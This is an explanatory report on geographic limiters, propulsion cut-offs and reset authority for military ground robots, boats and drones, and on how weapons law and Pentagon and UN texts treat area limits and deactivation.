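A boat that loses propulsion also loses most of its steering, because a rudder needs water flowing past it and an outboard motor steers by its thrust. In a one-knot current, the boat would drift into a vessel moored 100 metres downstream in a little over three minutes. Cutting all power would also turn off the boat's lights and stop any radio broadcast of its position, so other crews would have less warning.

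If the boat's controller still works, a controlled stop with the power kept on is usually better in crowded water, because the engine can hold the boat in place against the current. If the controller has failed, mobility cut-off at least ends the thrust and leaves the lights and radio on while another boat comes to help. The case for cutting thrust at once is strong when a fast boat is heading for a crowded pier, because a slow drift does far less damage than a full-speed collision.

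#### An aircraft

Cutting propulsion to a drone in flight makes it crash. Without air resistance, a 25-kilogram drone falling from 120 metres would hit the ground with about 29,000 joules of kinetic energy, slightly more than a 500-kilogram ground robot has at 10 metres a second. Marshall and Everson still preferred a crash on the test range to a drone that flew away. The choice is different above a crowd, where a few more seconds of powered flight might bring the drone to empty ground.

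A drone should therefore turn back or land under power as long as its autopilot works, with a propulsion cut as the last resort. Mobility Engineering describes a Sagrad unit for large drones that turns off the motor's fuel source so that the aircraft comes down away from people and property. This depends on correctly estimating where the aircraft will fall.

A fixed-wing aircraft keeps gliding after its motor is cut. One that glides 10 metres forward for every metre it descends could travel 1.2 kilometres from a height of 120 metres. To stop it sooner, the limiter would also have to release a parachute or move the control surfaces to force a steep descent, and the limiter would need its own power and wiring to do so.

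## Who may restart a stopped robot or change its box

Because a mobility cut-off leaves the radio on, an operator can restart a stopped robot from kilometres away, and headquarters can send it a larger authorised box. Anyone who can send either command can undo the limit, including a tired operator or an enemy with a captured handset. The designer has to decide who may send these commands and how the limiter will check where they came from.

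### Latched stops

A latched stop stays in force until someone deliberately resets it, even if its cause has gone. Emergency stops in factories work this way. IDEC's *Intended resetting* quotes the international standard ISO 13850, which requires the reset to be an "intentional human action". According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, the reset must not restart the machine. It only permits a restart, which needs a separate command. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) similarly advises that starting up or re-initialising a military robot should not make it move.

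Without a latch, a limiter could restore drive power by itself. In the earlier example, a robot with brakes, moving at a steady 10 metres a second, loses power 27 metres from the edge and stops about 9 metres from it. The margin for a stationary robot is 5.5 metres, so the robot would again count as safely inside. The limiter would close the switch, and the faulty software would drive the robot towards the edge again. This might happen several times before the robot stopped too close to the edge to restart.

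Stops caused by a missing satellite position are different, because jamming does not suggest that the driving software has failed. *Manual reset function* reproduces a machinery-safety clause that allows this distinction. After an automatic safeguard stops a machine, the stop must last until it is safe to restart, but a person has to confirm the reset only if the risk assessment requires it. A limiter could therefore hold every boundary stop until a person resets it, but clear a jamming stop itself after perhaps 30 seconds of good positions well inside the box. Otherwise a few minutes of jamming could strand a robot for the rest of the day if its radio was also blocked. Spoofing is easier to detect when the robot is stationary, because the new position should match the place where it stopped.

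### Reset by hand or by radio

To reset a robot by hand, a crew member turns a key on it. The crew member can first check the tracks, the load and whether anyone is close by, and nobody can imitate the key by radio. But someone has to reach the robot, and a crew 3 kilometres away needs about 42 minutes each way on foot, possibly in view of enemy drones. If each of the 63 wrong stops a month in the earlier invented example required such a trip, and each trip had a 1 per cent chance of a casualty (also invented), there would be about one casualty every seven weeks. The Department of Defense advises putting people's safety ahead of saving a robot, so crews that followed this advice would abandon many robots.

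ISO (2015) has a separate clause on resetting emergency stops from wireless control stations. Factory staff can usually walk to the machine, but for a military robot, remote reset may be the only quick option. One operator can do it in seconds, which helps when the stop was needless. But the operator has a mission to finish and may be watching three other vehicles. If most stops turn out to be needless, operators will learn to reset before looking at the pictures. The limiter can restrain this habit by counting resets and requiring a second person's approval after, say, two in ten minutes.

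Requiring two people to approve every reset guards better against a bad decision than requiring one. If one person wrongly approves a restart one time in 20, two people who err independently would both do so one time in 400. The real gain is smaller because both may be relying on the same misleading information. In combat, the main drawback is the wait for the second person. If each person is reachable 90 per cent of the time, a fixed pair is available 81 per cent of the time, while at least two of four authorised people are available 99.6 per cent of the time. That calculation fails if jamming cuts off all four at once.

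The Department of Defense recommends requiring at least two independent, validated messages in the right order for safety-significant commands. A single operator can send both by taking two separate actions. Requiring two messages protects against a slip of the hand or a corrupted message, but not against that operator's poor judgement.

A digital signature can support any of these rules, although it identifies the key that produced a command, not the person holding the handset. The Army's drone kill switch, which also had a revive command, used one-byte messages, too short to hold a signature. Marshall and Everson had shortened the messages because their radios crashed when more than twenty 19-byte messages arrived together. Resets are rare, and a signed one might be 100 bytes long, which takes less than a second to send even at 1,200 bits a second.

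An enemy could record a signed reset and replay it after the next stop. To prevent this, the limiter can include a new random number in each stop report and accept only a reset that contains that number. The reset should also expire quickly. The Department of Defense recommends considering a time of validity for all safety-significant commands and limiting how long undelivered messages remain valid. Without such a limit, a reset delayed for 20 minutes by a blocked radio could restart a robot after people had gathered around it.

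The guide distinguishes the person in command, who grants and withdraws authority, from whoever is controlling the robot. A limiter that blocks an operator's reset enforces the commander's order against someone without the authority to change it. The guide also recommends that a robot never subvert an authorised human's control. The limiter is consistent with this only if someone with the authority to change the order can release the robot.

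Authority can also be lost when one operator hands a robot to another. The Department of Defense advises the first operator to keep control until the second has confirmed receiving all the necessary data. For a stopped robot, that data should include why it was stopped.

### Heartbeats and short radio gaps

A working link can still lose some of its heartbeats, the regular messages that show it is up. Marshall and Everson found that when eight of the Army's kill-switch units answered at once, the station might receive only four answers. A unit's light turned off after 15 misses in a row. If each answer had an even chance of getting through, at 6.67 heartbeats a second, that would happen by chance about once every 2.7 hours. Three misses in a row would happen every 2.4 seconds, so an alarm set at three would be useless.

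Hills and buildings cause longer gaps in radio contact. A robot that crosses 100 metres of ground behind a ridge at 5 metres a second may be out of contact for 20 seconds. If it stops after 10 seconds without contact, it will be in the middle of the radio shadow, where a reset cannot reach it. Stopping is also not needed to keep the robot in its box, because the limiter enforces the box without the radio link. A brief gap should therefore change the operator's display but not the robot's movement.

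A long loss of contact strengthens the case for putting the robot in a safe state, because the commander cannot recall it if civilians or friendly troops enter the area. A Department of Defense guide recommends that a robot go to a safe state after a preset time without contact, and that it distinguish planned from unexpected losses of contact. The safe state can include movement. In one of the guide's examples, a ground robot that lost its command signal drove at reduced speed to a preset exit point.

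Drone autopilots offer similar choices. By default, according to ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration*, the autopilot treats the link as lost after 10 seconds without a heartbeat signal, and the aircraft can then switch to a preplanned route. The settings for a 2014 competition made the aircraft circle for two minutes before flying home, which gave the link time to recover. For PX4, another autopilot program, *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* lists responses that include holding position, returning, landing and ending the flight.

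A ground robot could have two time limits for lost contact. After one minute, the autonomy computer would drive the robot toward a recovery point with good reception. After 20 minutes, the limiter would cut the drive wherever the robot was. An enemy could still halt the robot by jamming the link for 20 minutes, so a commander might allow a supply cart more time than an armed robot.

A heartbeat tests the link in only one direction. ArduPilot warns that an aircraft may be receiving heartbeats while the ground station receives nothing from it. The robot should therefore number its status messages, and the station should acknowledge each number. The acknowledgements also need authentication, or an enemy could fake them and keep the time limits from running out.

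Waiting for repeated evidence is a bigger drawback when the evidence is about position. PX4 can require several successive readings outside the fence before it counts a breach. If a limiter took five readings a second and waited for five of them, it would act 0.8 seconds later, and the margin needed at 10 metres a second would grow from 27 to 41 metres.

### Six combinations of position and link

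In the table, a robot is "inside" if it is far enough from the edge for its current speed. "Outside" includes a robot that has stopped between the stop boundary and the hard boundary, which is where the limiter will stop most runaways. "Unknown" means the satellite position is missing or doubtful. A link is "lost" after the first time limit.

| Position | Link | What the robot should do | Who decides | Where designers differ |
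|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | Alive | Drive normally | The operator, within the commander's box | Whether one operator may reset a needless stop |
| Inside | Lost | Go to a recovery point, and stop at the second time limit | The commander, before departure | How long the robot may continue, especially if armed |
| Outside | Alive | Stay stopped and report | The commander approves a way back, and the operator drives | Whether the operator may approve a short move alone |
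| Outside | Lost | Stay stopped and listen | The commander, who can wait or send a crew | Whether a preloaded way back may open after a delay |
| Unknown | Alive | Drive on while the usable box shrinks, then stop | The commander sets the rule, and two people approve any release | Whether camera pictures are enough to locate the robot |
| Unknown | Lost | Follow the same shrinking box, and resume only with a checked position | The commander, before departure | Whether to stop at once, and whether the stop may clear itself |

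If a robot has stopped outside its box and lost its radio link, it is safer for it to wait than to drive back, unless a separate backup controller can do the driving. If the robot instead followed a preloaded return route after, say, an hour, the software that drove it out would probably be driving again, with nobody watching.

Designers disagree most about the two unknown cases. In ArduPilot, losing GPS for three seconds can send an aircraft onto a preplanned route, as can losing the link. If both are lost, an optional setting ends the flight, normally by crashing the aircraft. This suits a competition in which keeping aircraft inside the permitted airspace matters more than saving them. A ground robot can stop without being destroyed, so stopping it immediately is more attractive. However, an enemy can jam both signals at once, and the shrinking box already limits how far the robot can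 go, so losing the link as well as GPS is a weak reason to stop it sooner.

A robot's condition can also change after it stops. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes an autopilot that takes the more severe action when several failures occur together. By the same reasoning, a robot that stopped outside its box and then lost its satellite position should stay stopped, because missing information should never release a stopped robot.

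### The box as a signed order

An authorised box gives a machine permission to move, so an army should treat it as an order rather than a map setting. Order 14 for robot 7 might list the corners of the area, take effect at 06:00 universal time, expire at 14:00 and replace order 13. It would also include the rules to follow if the robot loses its position or link, and the signature of the officer who issued it.

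To sign the file, the officer's computer calculates a short fingerprint of the whole text and combines it with a secret key to produce the signature. Changing any digit in the text changes the fingerprint. The limiter recalculates the fingerprint and uses its checking key to confirm that the signature matches. It also confirms that the order is for this robot, is in date and has a higher number than the current order. If any check fails, the limiter rejects the whole file and keeps the old box until that box expires.

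*PCARNN-DCBF* divides the work in a similar way for road vehicles. An outside service may send a boundary or a stop request, but only the vehicle's own safety controller may operate the brakes and steering, after validating the request.

Different keys should authorize different actions. An operator's key might reset a stop within the current box, while enlarging the box would require signatures from the commander and a second officer. Shrinking the box can require less approval, because it only removes permission. If civilians enter one end of the area, the operator should be able to remove that end at once. Someone who stole the operator's key could use this power to halt the robot, but not to send it into a village.

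The limiter also needs a record of changes, like the audit trail that Dill and colleagues describe for Safeguard's boundary data. Each entry would give the order number, the signer, the time, the reason and the fingerprint of the previous entry. If someone deleted or altered an entry, the fingerprint stored in the next one would no longer match. Headquarters should keep a copy, since the robot may burn or be captured. The record should include rejected orders too, because a series of bad signatures may be the first sign of an attack.

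A signature does not catch a mistyped corner, so a second person still has to check the coordinates.

### Return corridors and timed releases

An ordinary reset cannot always get a robot moving again, even if it is still inside the hard boundary. In the earlier example, a robot whose throttle sticks open stops 5 metres from the edge. A stationary robot needs a margin of 5.5 metres, so the limiter would cut the power again immediately after a reset.

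A return corridor is a narrow area that joins the robot's position to the authorised box. Staff draw it on a map or a recent drone picture, and the commander signs it as a temporary addition to the current order. The limiter must treat the corridor and the box as a single area, or it will stop the robot at the edge they share. The corridor must also extend past the robot on every side by at least the margin. At 1 metre a second the margin is 6.6 metres, so for the robot 5 metres inside the edge, the temporary boundary would lie about 1.6 metres beyond the old one. If that strip is mined or contains a house, the commander should not sign the corridor, and a crew will have to tow the robot.

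The width of the corridor also limits the speed. In a corridor 20 metres wide, a robot with brakes can drive along the centre line at up to about 3.4 metres a second without the limiter stopping it. The corridor does not have to lead back to the starting point. The Department of Defense recommends that operators be able to set alternative recovery points during a mission, partly because the robot may have gone too far to return.

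The limiter cannot enforce a corridor without a reliable position. Two authorised people can then approve a timed release, for example 20 seconds of driving at no more than 1 metre a second, while the operator steers by camera. The limiter measures speed from wheel sensors and cuts the power if the robot goes faster or the time runs out. If the robot goes the wrong way for the whole period, it travels about 22 metres, including its stopping distance. Without the speed limit, a robot with a stuck throttle and a top speed of 10 metres a second could cover 175 metres in 20 seconds.

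In either case, a person should steer the robot through a connection that bypasses the autonomy computer. That computer should not drive again until someone has found out why it drove the robot toward the edge of its box.

### Can a limit that people can lift still protect anyone?

If one operator can restart the robot and enlarge its box by radio without restriction, the limiter still stops faulty software, which cannot override an open power switch or sign its own reset. But it only delays a careless or overconfident operator, so a critic would have a strong argument that the limiter is merely advisory for operators.

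An outer box that nobody can change by radio would address much of this objection. A technician loads it through a physical plug before departure, and no later order can take the robot outside it. The commander can move or enlarge the working box within it during the mission, but nobody can remotely authorise a trip to a town beyond the outer boundary, even with every key. The limiter can also cap the number of timed releases. Three releases of the kind described above could take the robot about 65 metres in the wrong direction, so the outer boundary should lie at least that far beyond the working box, plus an allowance for position error.

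The opposite objection is that requiring a reset by hand strands robots and endangers the people sent to recover them. This seems right for most stops near the front, where a needless stop would put a crew at risk to save a replaceable machine. It is less convincing on a test range or well behind friendly lines, where a crew can reach the robot safely and may find the fault by inspecting it. No published trial appears to compare reset rules on military ground robots, so an army would have to measure how often each rule strands a robot and how often it allows a faulty one to restart.

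Even near the front, restarting a robot should require a visit if the limiter has failed its own self-test or its power switch has welded shut. A remote reset would restart a robot that the limiter might be unable to stop again. According to *Manual reset function*, a reset should work only if all the machine's safety functions are operative. The crew must approach such a robot with care. The Department of Defense advises treating any robot, including one that has been out of sight or out of contact, as unsafe until someone has verified its state.

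## What military policy and weapons law ask of geographic limits and deactivation

No treaty appears to require a military robot to carry a geofence or a propulsion cut-off. The binding law of war concerns the effects of attacks on people and property. The texts that mention areas, time limits or deactivation are mostly national policies, political pledges or drafts. Most cover only weapons and so exclude supply robots, even though a supply robot can run someone over.

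### Rules that already bind armies

International humanitarian law, the treaties and customs that govern armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to rifles. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties in detail for the states that have joined it. The United States and Türkiye have not joined, although the United States accepts some of its rules as customary law.

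Article 51 of the Protocol prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. It also prohibits bombarding separate military targets in a town as if they were a single target. A commander therefore cannot treat an authorised box as a target. If the box contains two gun positions with a row of houses between them, the commander may approve attacks on the guns but not on everything in the box.

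Article 57 comes closest to a duty to deactivate. People carrying out an attack must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. They can do this only while they have a way to stop the weapon. A limiter reacts only to position, so it would not halt an attack if a school bus arrived. But it leaves the radio on after stopping the robot, so if the gun still works, the operator can still call off its attack.

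Article 36 requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Reviewers could use a limiter's measured stopping distances and failure rates as evidence of where the robot can go, but they would need other evidence of what it shoots at.

### The Pentagon's directive

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) sets a more specific rule for American forces. It covers autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets by themselves once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets an operator selects. It does not cover unarmed vehicles. Testing and training must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, geographic area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or obtain more input from the operator before continuing.

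The Department of Defense required only a time limit in 2012 and added the area limit in 2023. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, notes this addition but also that the requirement was softened. Measures that had to "ensure" the result in 2012 now have to "provide sufficient confidence" in it. Breaking Defense reported that the revision imposed no major new limits on developing such weapons. That is consistent with an added area limit, because the directive sets no maximum area and no failure rate.

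This clause governs engagements, meaning attacks, so a robot breaches it by attacking something outside the area the commander intended, even if the robot is parked inside its geofence. Driving 3 kilometres beyond the geofence without firing is not a breach. Because a stopped robot can keep firing, the limiter would also have to inhibit the weapon to help meet the clause, or the operator would have to use the live radio to decide whether the attack should continue.

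The Department of Defense also requires safety features, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that an unintended attack or outside interference could cause. Locked settings and signed boxes would help meet this requirement. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive their review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic urged the department to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent.

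The directive's wording may soon change, because on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days. That deadline falls in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Gallego (2026), a senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary that the existing procedures keep weapons "geographically delimited in use" and allow for termination. He asked how the department would reduce the risks of a revision that shortened testing or curtailed human judgement. He also objected to the "compressed" timetable, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). No revised directive appears to have been public by late November, so people outside the department cannot tell whether the area limit will survive. A Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to Arms Control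 Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's vote does not make them law.

### Principles on disengaging and deactivating

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. NATO put nearly the same wording into its AI strategy of October 2021. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, gives disengagement and deactivation as examples of safeguards against failure. More than 50 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not.

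None of these texts specifies how fast a shutdown must happen, who must be able to order it or which functions it must disable. A limiter addresses one kind of unintended behaviour, leaving the permitted area. It cannot detect, for example, that a camera program has mistaken a tractor for a tank.

### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and monitors respect for humanitarian law, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2021, it called for a ban on those that are unpredictable or that target people. For all others, it called for limits on target types and the duration, area and scale of use, as well as human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation.

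States discuss these questions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty of 1980 whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its expert meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. One draft from the expert group, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December, contains much that resembles a limiter. It recommends that states:

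- limit the duration, geographical scope and number of engagements
- prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention
- ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself
- limit its operation to a "defined perimeter"

States "should" do all of these things, but the draft is stricter about effects. It prohibits using an autonomous weapon whose effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. A perimeter is one way to limit effects, but a state that drew one would still have to comply with the prohibition.

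The December wording is evidence of what delegations were considering but does not establish what they agreed. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists another draft from June and two draft reports before the final one. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained on 3 September that he had removed a paragraph dealing with manufacturing, among other things, because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria regretted its removal.

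The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, predictability or reliability. It still affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement.

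The report is not legally binding. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations and do not rule out autonomous navigation within limits that a person has authorised. A robot that chooses its own path inside an area set by a commander would fit that description.

The CCW's review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave the experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and urged governments to act on 163 states' call for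 negotiations. This process is unlikely to produce a binding rule before the end of 2028, and any such rule would bind only the states that joined it.

### What mine law requires of automatic shut-offs

The December draft's terms for automatic shut-off also appear in an older protocol to the same convention, the CCW's amended mine protocol of 1996. That protocol defines three mechanisms, each with a rough counterpart on a robot.

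| Term | Definition in the protocol | Rough counterpart on an armed robot |
|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction | An automatic mechanism, built in or attached, that destroys the munition | A charge that blows up the robot without a command |
| Self-neutralisation | A built-in automatic mechanism that makes the munition inoperable | A device that permanently opens the firing circuit |
| Self-deactivation | The munition becomes inoperable because an essential part, such as a battery, irreversibly runs out | A firing circuit that runs on a battery nobody can recharge |

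A mobility cut-off is none of these, because it leaves the weapon working and an authorised person can reverse it.

The protocol sets reliability figures for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 per cent of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one in 1,000 activated mines still works as a mine after 120 days. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and gives no percentages.

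Few rules of weapons law set a maximum failure rate for safeguards. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a limiter fails no more than once in 1,000 runaways, an army would need about 3,000 consecutive tests without a failure. NASA cut the motors of its drones in flight twice in 2020.

Mine law also uses perimeters. Soldiers may lay anti-personnel mines by hand without these mechanisms if they mark the area, monitor it, and fence it or otherwise keep civilians out. A geofence confines the robot without keeping civilians out, and a farmer walking into the area cannot see its edge. To protect civilians as a marked minefield does, an army would have to add signs, fences or guards, which few units could do on a moving front.

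The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines for its members, including those that reliably self-destruct. The members decided that a time limit was not enough, because a working mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. Several states near Russia have since left the convention.

Whether a text is binding also affects how easily a government can abandon it:

| Text | Whom it binds | How a government can change or leave it |
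|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | States that have joined | With a year's notice, or longer if the state is at war |
| Amended mine protocol | States that have joined | With a year's notice, or longer if the state is at war |
| Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's AI principles | The US Department of Defense | The department can rewrite them |
| NATO's AI principles | Nobody in law, though the allies have committed to them politically | The allies can agree on new ones |
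| 2023 political declaration | Nobody in law | A state can withdraw its endorsement |
| UN experts' report of 2026 | Nobody | The experts can go further in the next two years |

### From an authorised area to a lawful attack

An argument for using the limiter on armed robots might run as follows:

1. A commander has checked an area and authorised the robot to operate in it.
2. The limiter keeps the robot inside the area.
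3. Therefore the effects of its weapon stay inside the area.
4. Therefore its attacks are lawful.

The commander's check can go out of date, for example if refugees enter the box after the staff have drawn it. An expiry time reduces this risk. The limiter keeps the robot inside the box only if its position estimate is correct, its brakes hold and its margin is wide enough. Even if the check is still valid and the robot stays inside, the statement about the weapon's effects does not follow, because the robot's bullets can travel outside the box.

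The US Army's manual for the M2, the standard American .50-calibre machine gun, gives a maximum effective range of 1,830 metres and a maximum range of 6,764 metres, which is how far a bullet that misses can travel. From the middle of the 200-metre box, the gun could hit targets across about 10.5 square kilometres, more than 260 times the area of the box. Stray bullets could land anywhere in about 144 square kilometres. To contain every possible shot from every point in the box, a commander would need an empty area nearly 14 kilometres across. Even the lighter M249, on the robot that Morin and colleagues patented, can send a bullet about 3,600 metres, far beyond the box.

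The argument works better for a munition that explodes where it arrives, such as a small attack drone. Limiting where the drone goes also limits where it explodes, and the commander can allow for the blast and fragments by drawing a smaller box. If fragments can fly 150 metres, however, a 200-metre box is too small to allow for them.

For a robot with a gun, the argument also assumes that every shot the gun can fire, including misses and ricochets, will land in an area the commander has checked. If so, the effects stay within an area the commander knows about, but the attacks may still be unlawful. For example, shooting a surrendering soldier is unlawful even well inside the geofence.

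Naming an area also does not amount to choosing a target. In the same United Nations transcript, the chair distinguishes between a particular formation that personnel have identified and a category of targets within which the system decides what to attack. In the second case, the system still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. An order to attack any tank inside a given area falls into the second case, however small the area is.

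### Limiting where the gun can fire

Staff on Army firing ranges already mark left and right limits of fire and keep people out of a danger zone that allows for ricochets. A robot would need the same limits in electronic form, enforced by a device that can stop the weapon from firing independently of the autonomy computer.

Limiting the gun's direction of fire reduces the danger area but not the range. If the gun may fire only within an arc of 30 degrees, stray bullets can still land anywhere in an area of about 12 square kilometres. The staff can reduce that area by choosing an arc with a hill behind it.

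The limits have to be compass directions, because an arc set relative to the vehicle turns with it, so the device needs its own heading source. A receiver with one antenna calculates direction from movement and cannot give a heading once the limiter has stopped the robot. Two antennas about a metre apart can provide a heading while the robot is stationary. A heading error of 1 degree moves the line of fire 32 metres sideways at 1,830 metres and 118 metres at the gun's maximum range, so the blocked arc around a village must be wider than the village.

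The robot's position in the box also affects which directions must be blocked. Suppose a clinic lies 1,000 metres north of the centre of the 200-metre box. Its bearing is 5.7 degrees east of north from the box's western edge and 5.7 degrees west of north from the eastern edge. A fixed blocked arc must cover both bearings, while a device that recalculates the arc from the robot's current position can block less.

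Limiting a bullet's range means aiming the gun at the ground. On flat ground, a gun 1.5 metres high must point down by about 0.8 degrees to put a bullet into the earth within 100 metres. If the front of the robot rises by 1 degree as it climbs a bump, the gun points slightly upwards, so the device must measure tilt at the moment of each shot. Even then, a bullet that strikes hard ground can ricochet farther. The robot will be unable to engage some targets within these limits, and a unit under attack may resent that more than it would resent the robot stopping needlessly.

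### What the limiter's record can prove

The limiter's log can show whether the robot stayed inside the area its commander had approved, and when the limiter issued a warning or cut the power. A commander can use the log to decide whether the robot is fit for another mission. An investigator can use it to tell whether a robot left its area or had permission to be where it was.

The limiter's record doesn't show who or what the robot attacked, or why. Suppose a bullet kills a civilian 900 metres outside the box, and the record shows that the robot never left the box. The robot could still have fired the bullet, because it could easily have shot that far. The investigator also needs the barrel's direction, the time of each shot, the camera pictures and the operator's approvals, all timed by the same clock. The limiter's position data may also be wrong, so the investigator should compare it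 with wheel counts and the pictures.

A good record doesn't shift responsibility to the device. Under the December draft of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. An officer who approved a geofence around an occupied village could not blame the limiter for enforcing it.

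### Whether area limits give false assurance

Supporters of area limits point out that a commander cannot foresee everything a robot might meet in a whole province, but staff can study one field, look for civilians and choose an hour when the road is empty. A limited area also gives engineers a definite set of conditions to test. The ICRC treats such limits as part of a package with human supervision and restrictions on targets, and does not present any of them as sufficient alone.

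Geographic limits alone cannot meet campaigners' demands. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to A News. A robot that targets people would violate the proposed ban even if it were reliably confined to a small area. By contrast, Russia's delegate argued in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that existing law already applies, that there is no convincing case for extra restrictions, and that each state should choose its own methods of control.

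The worry about false assurance is justified for armed robots, because "the robot cannot leave its box" is easily mistaken for "nobody outside the box is in danger", even though shots can land outside it. A rule that requires only some geographic limit would also accept a box 30 kilometres wide, which limits very little. This is a reason to specify area limits more exactly rather than drop them, since a runaway robot with a loaded gun is worse than one that has stopped. The commander's order for an armed robot should list the area where it may drive separately from the area where its shots may land, and each area should have its own check for civilians.
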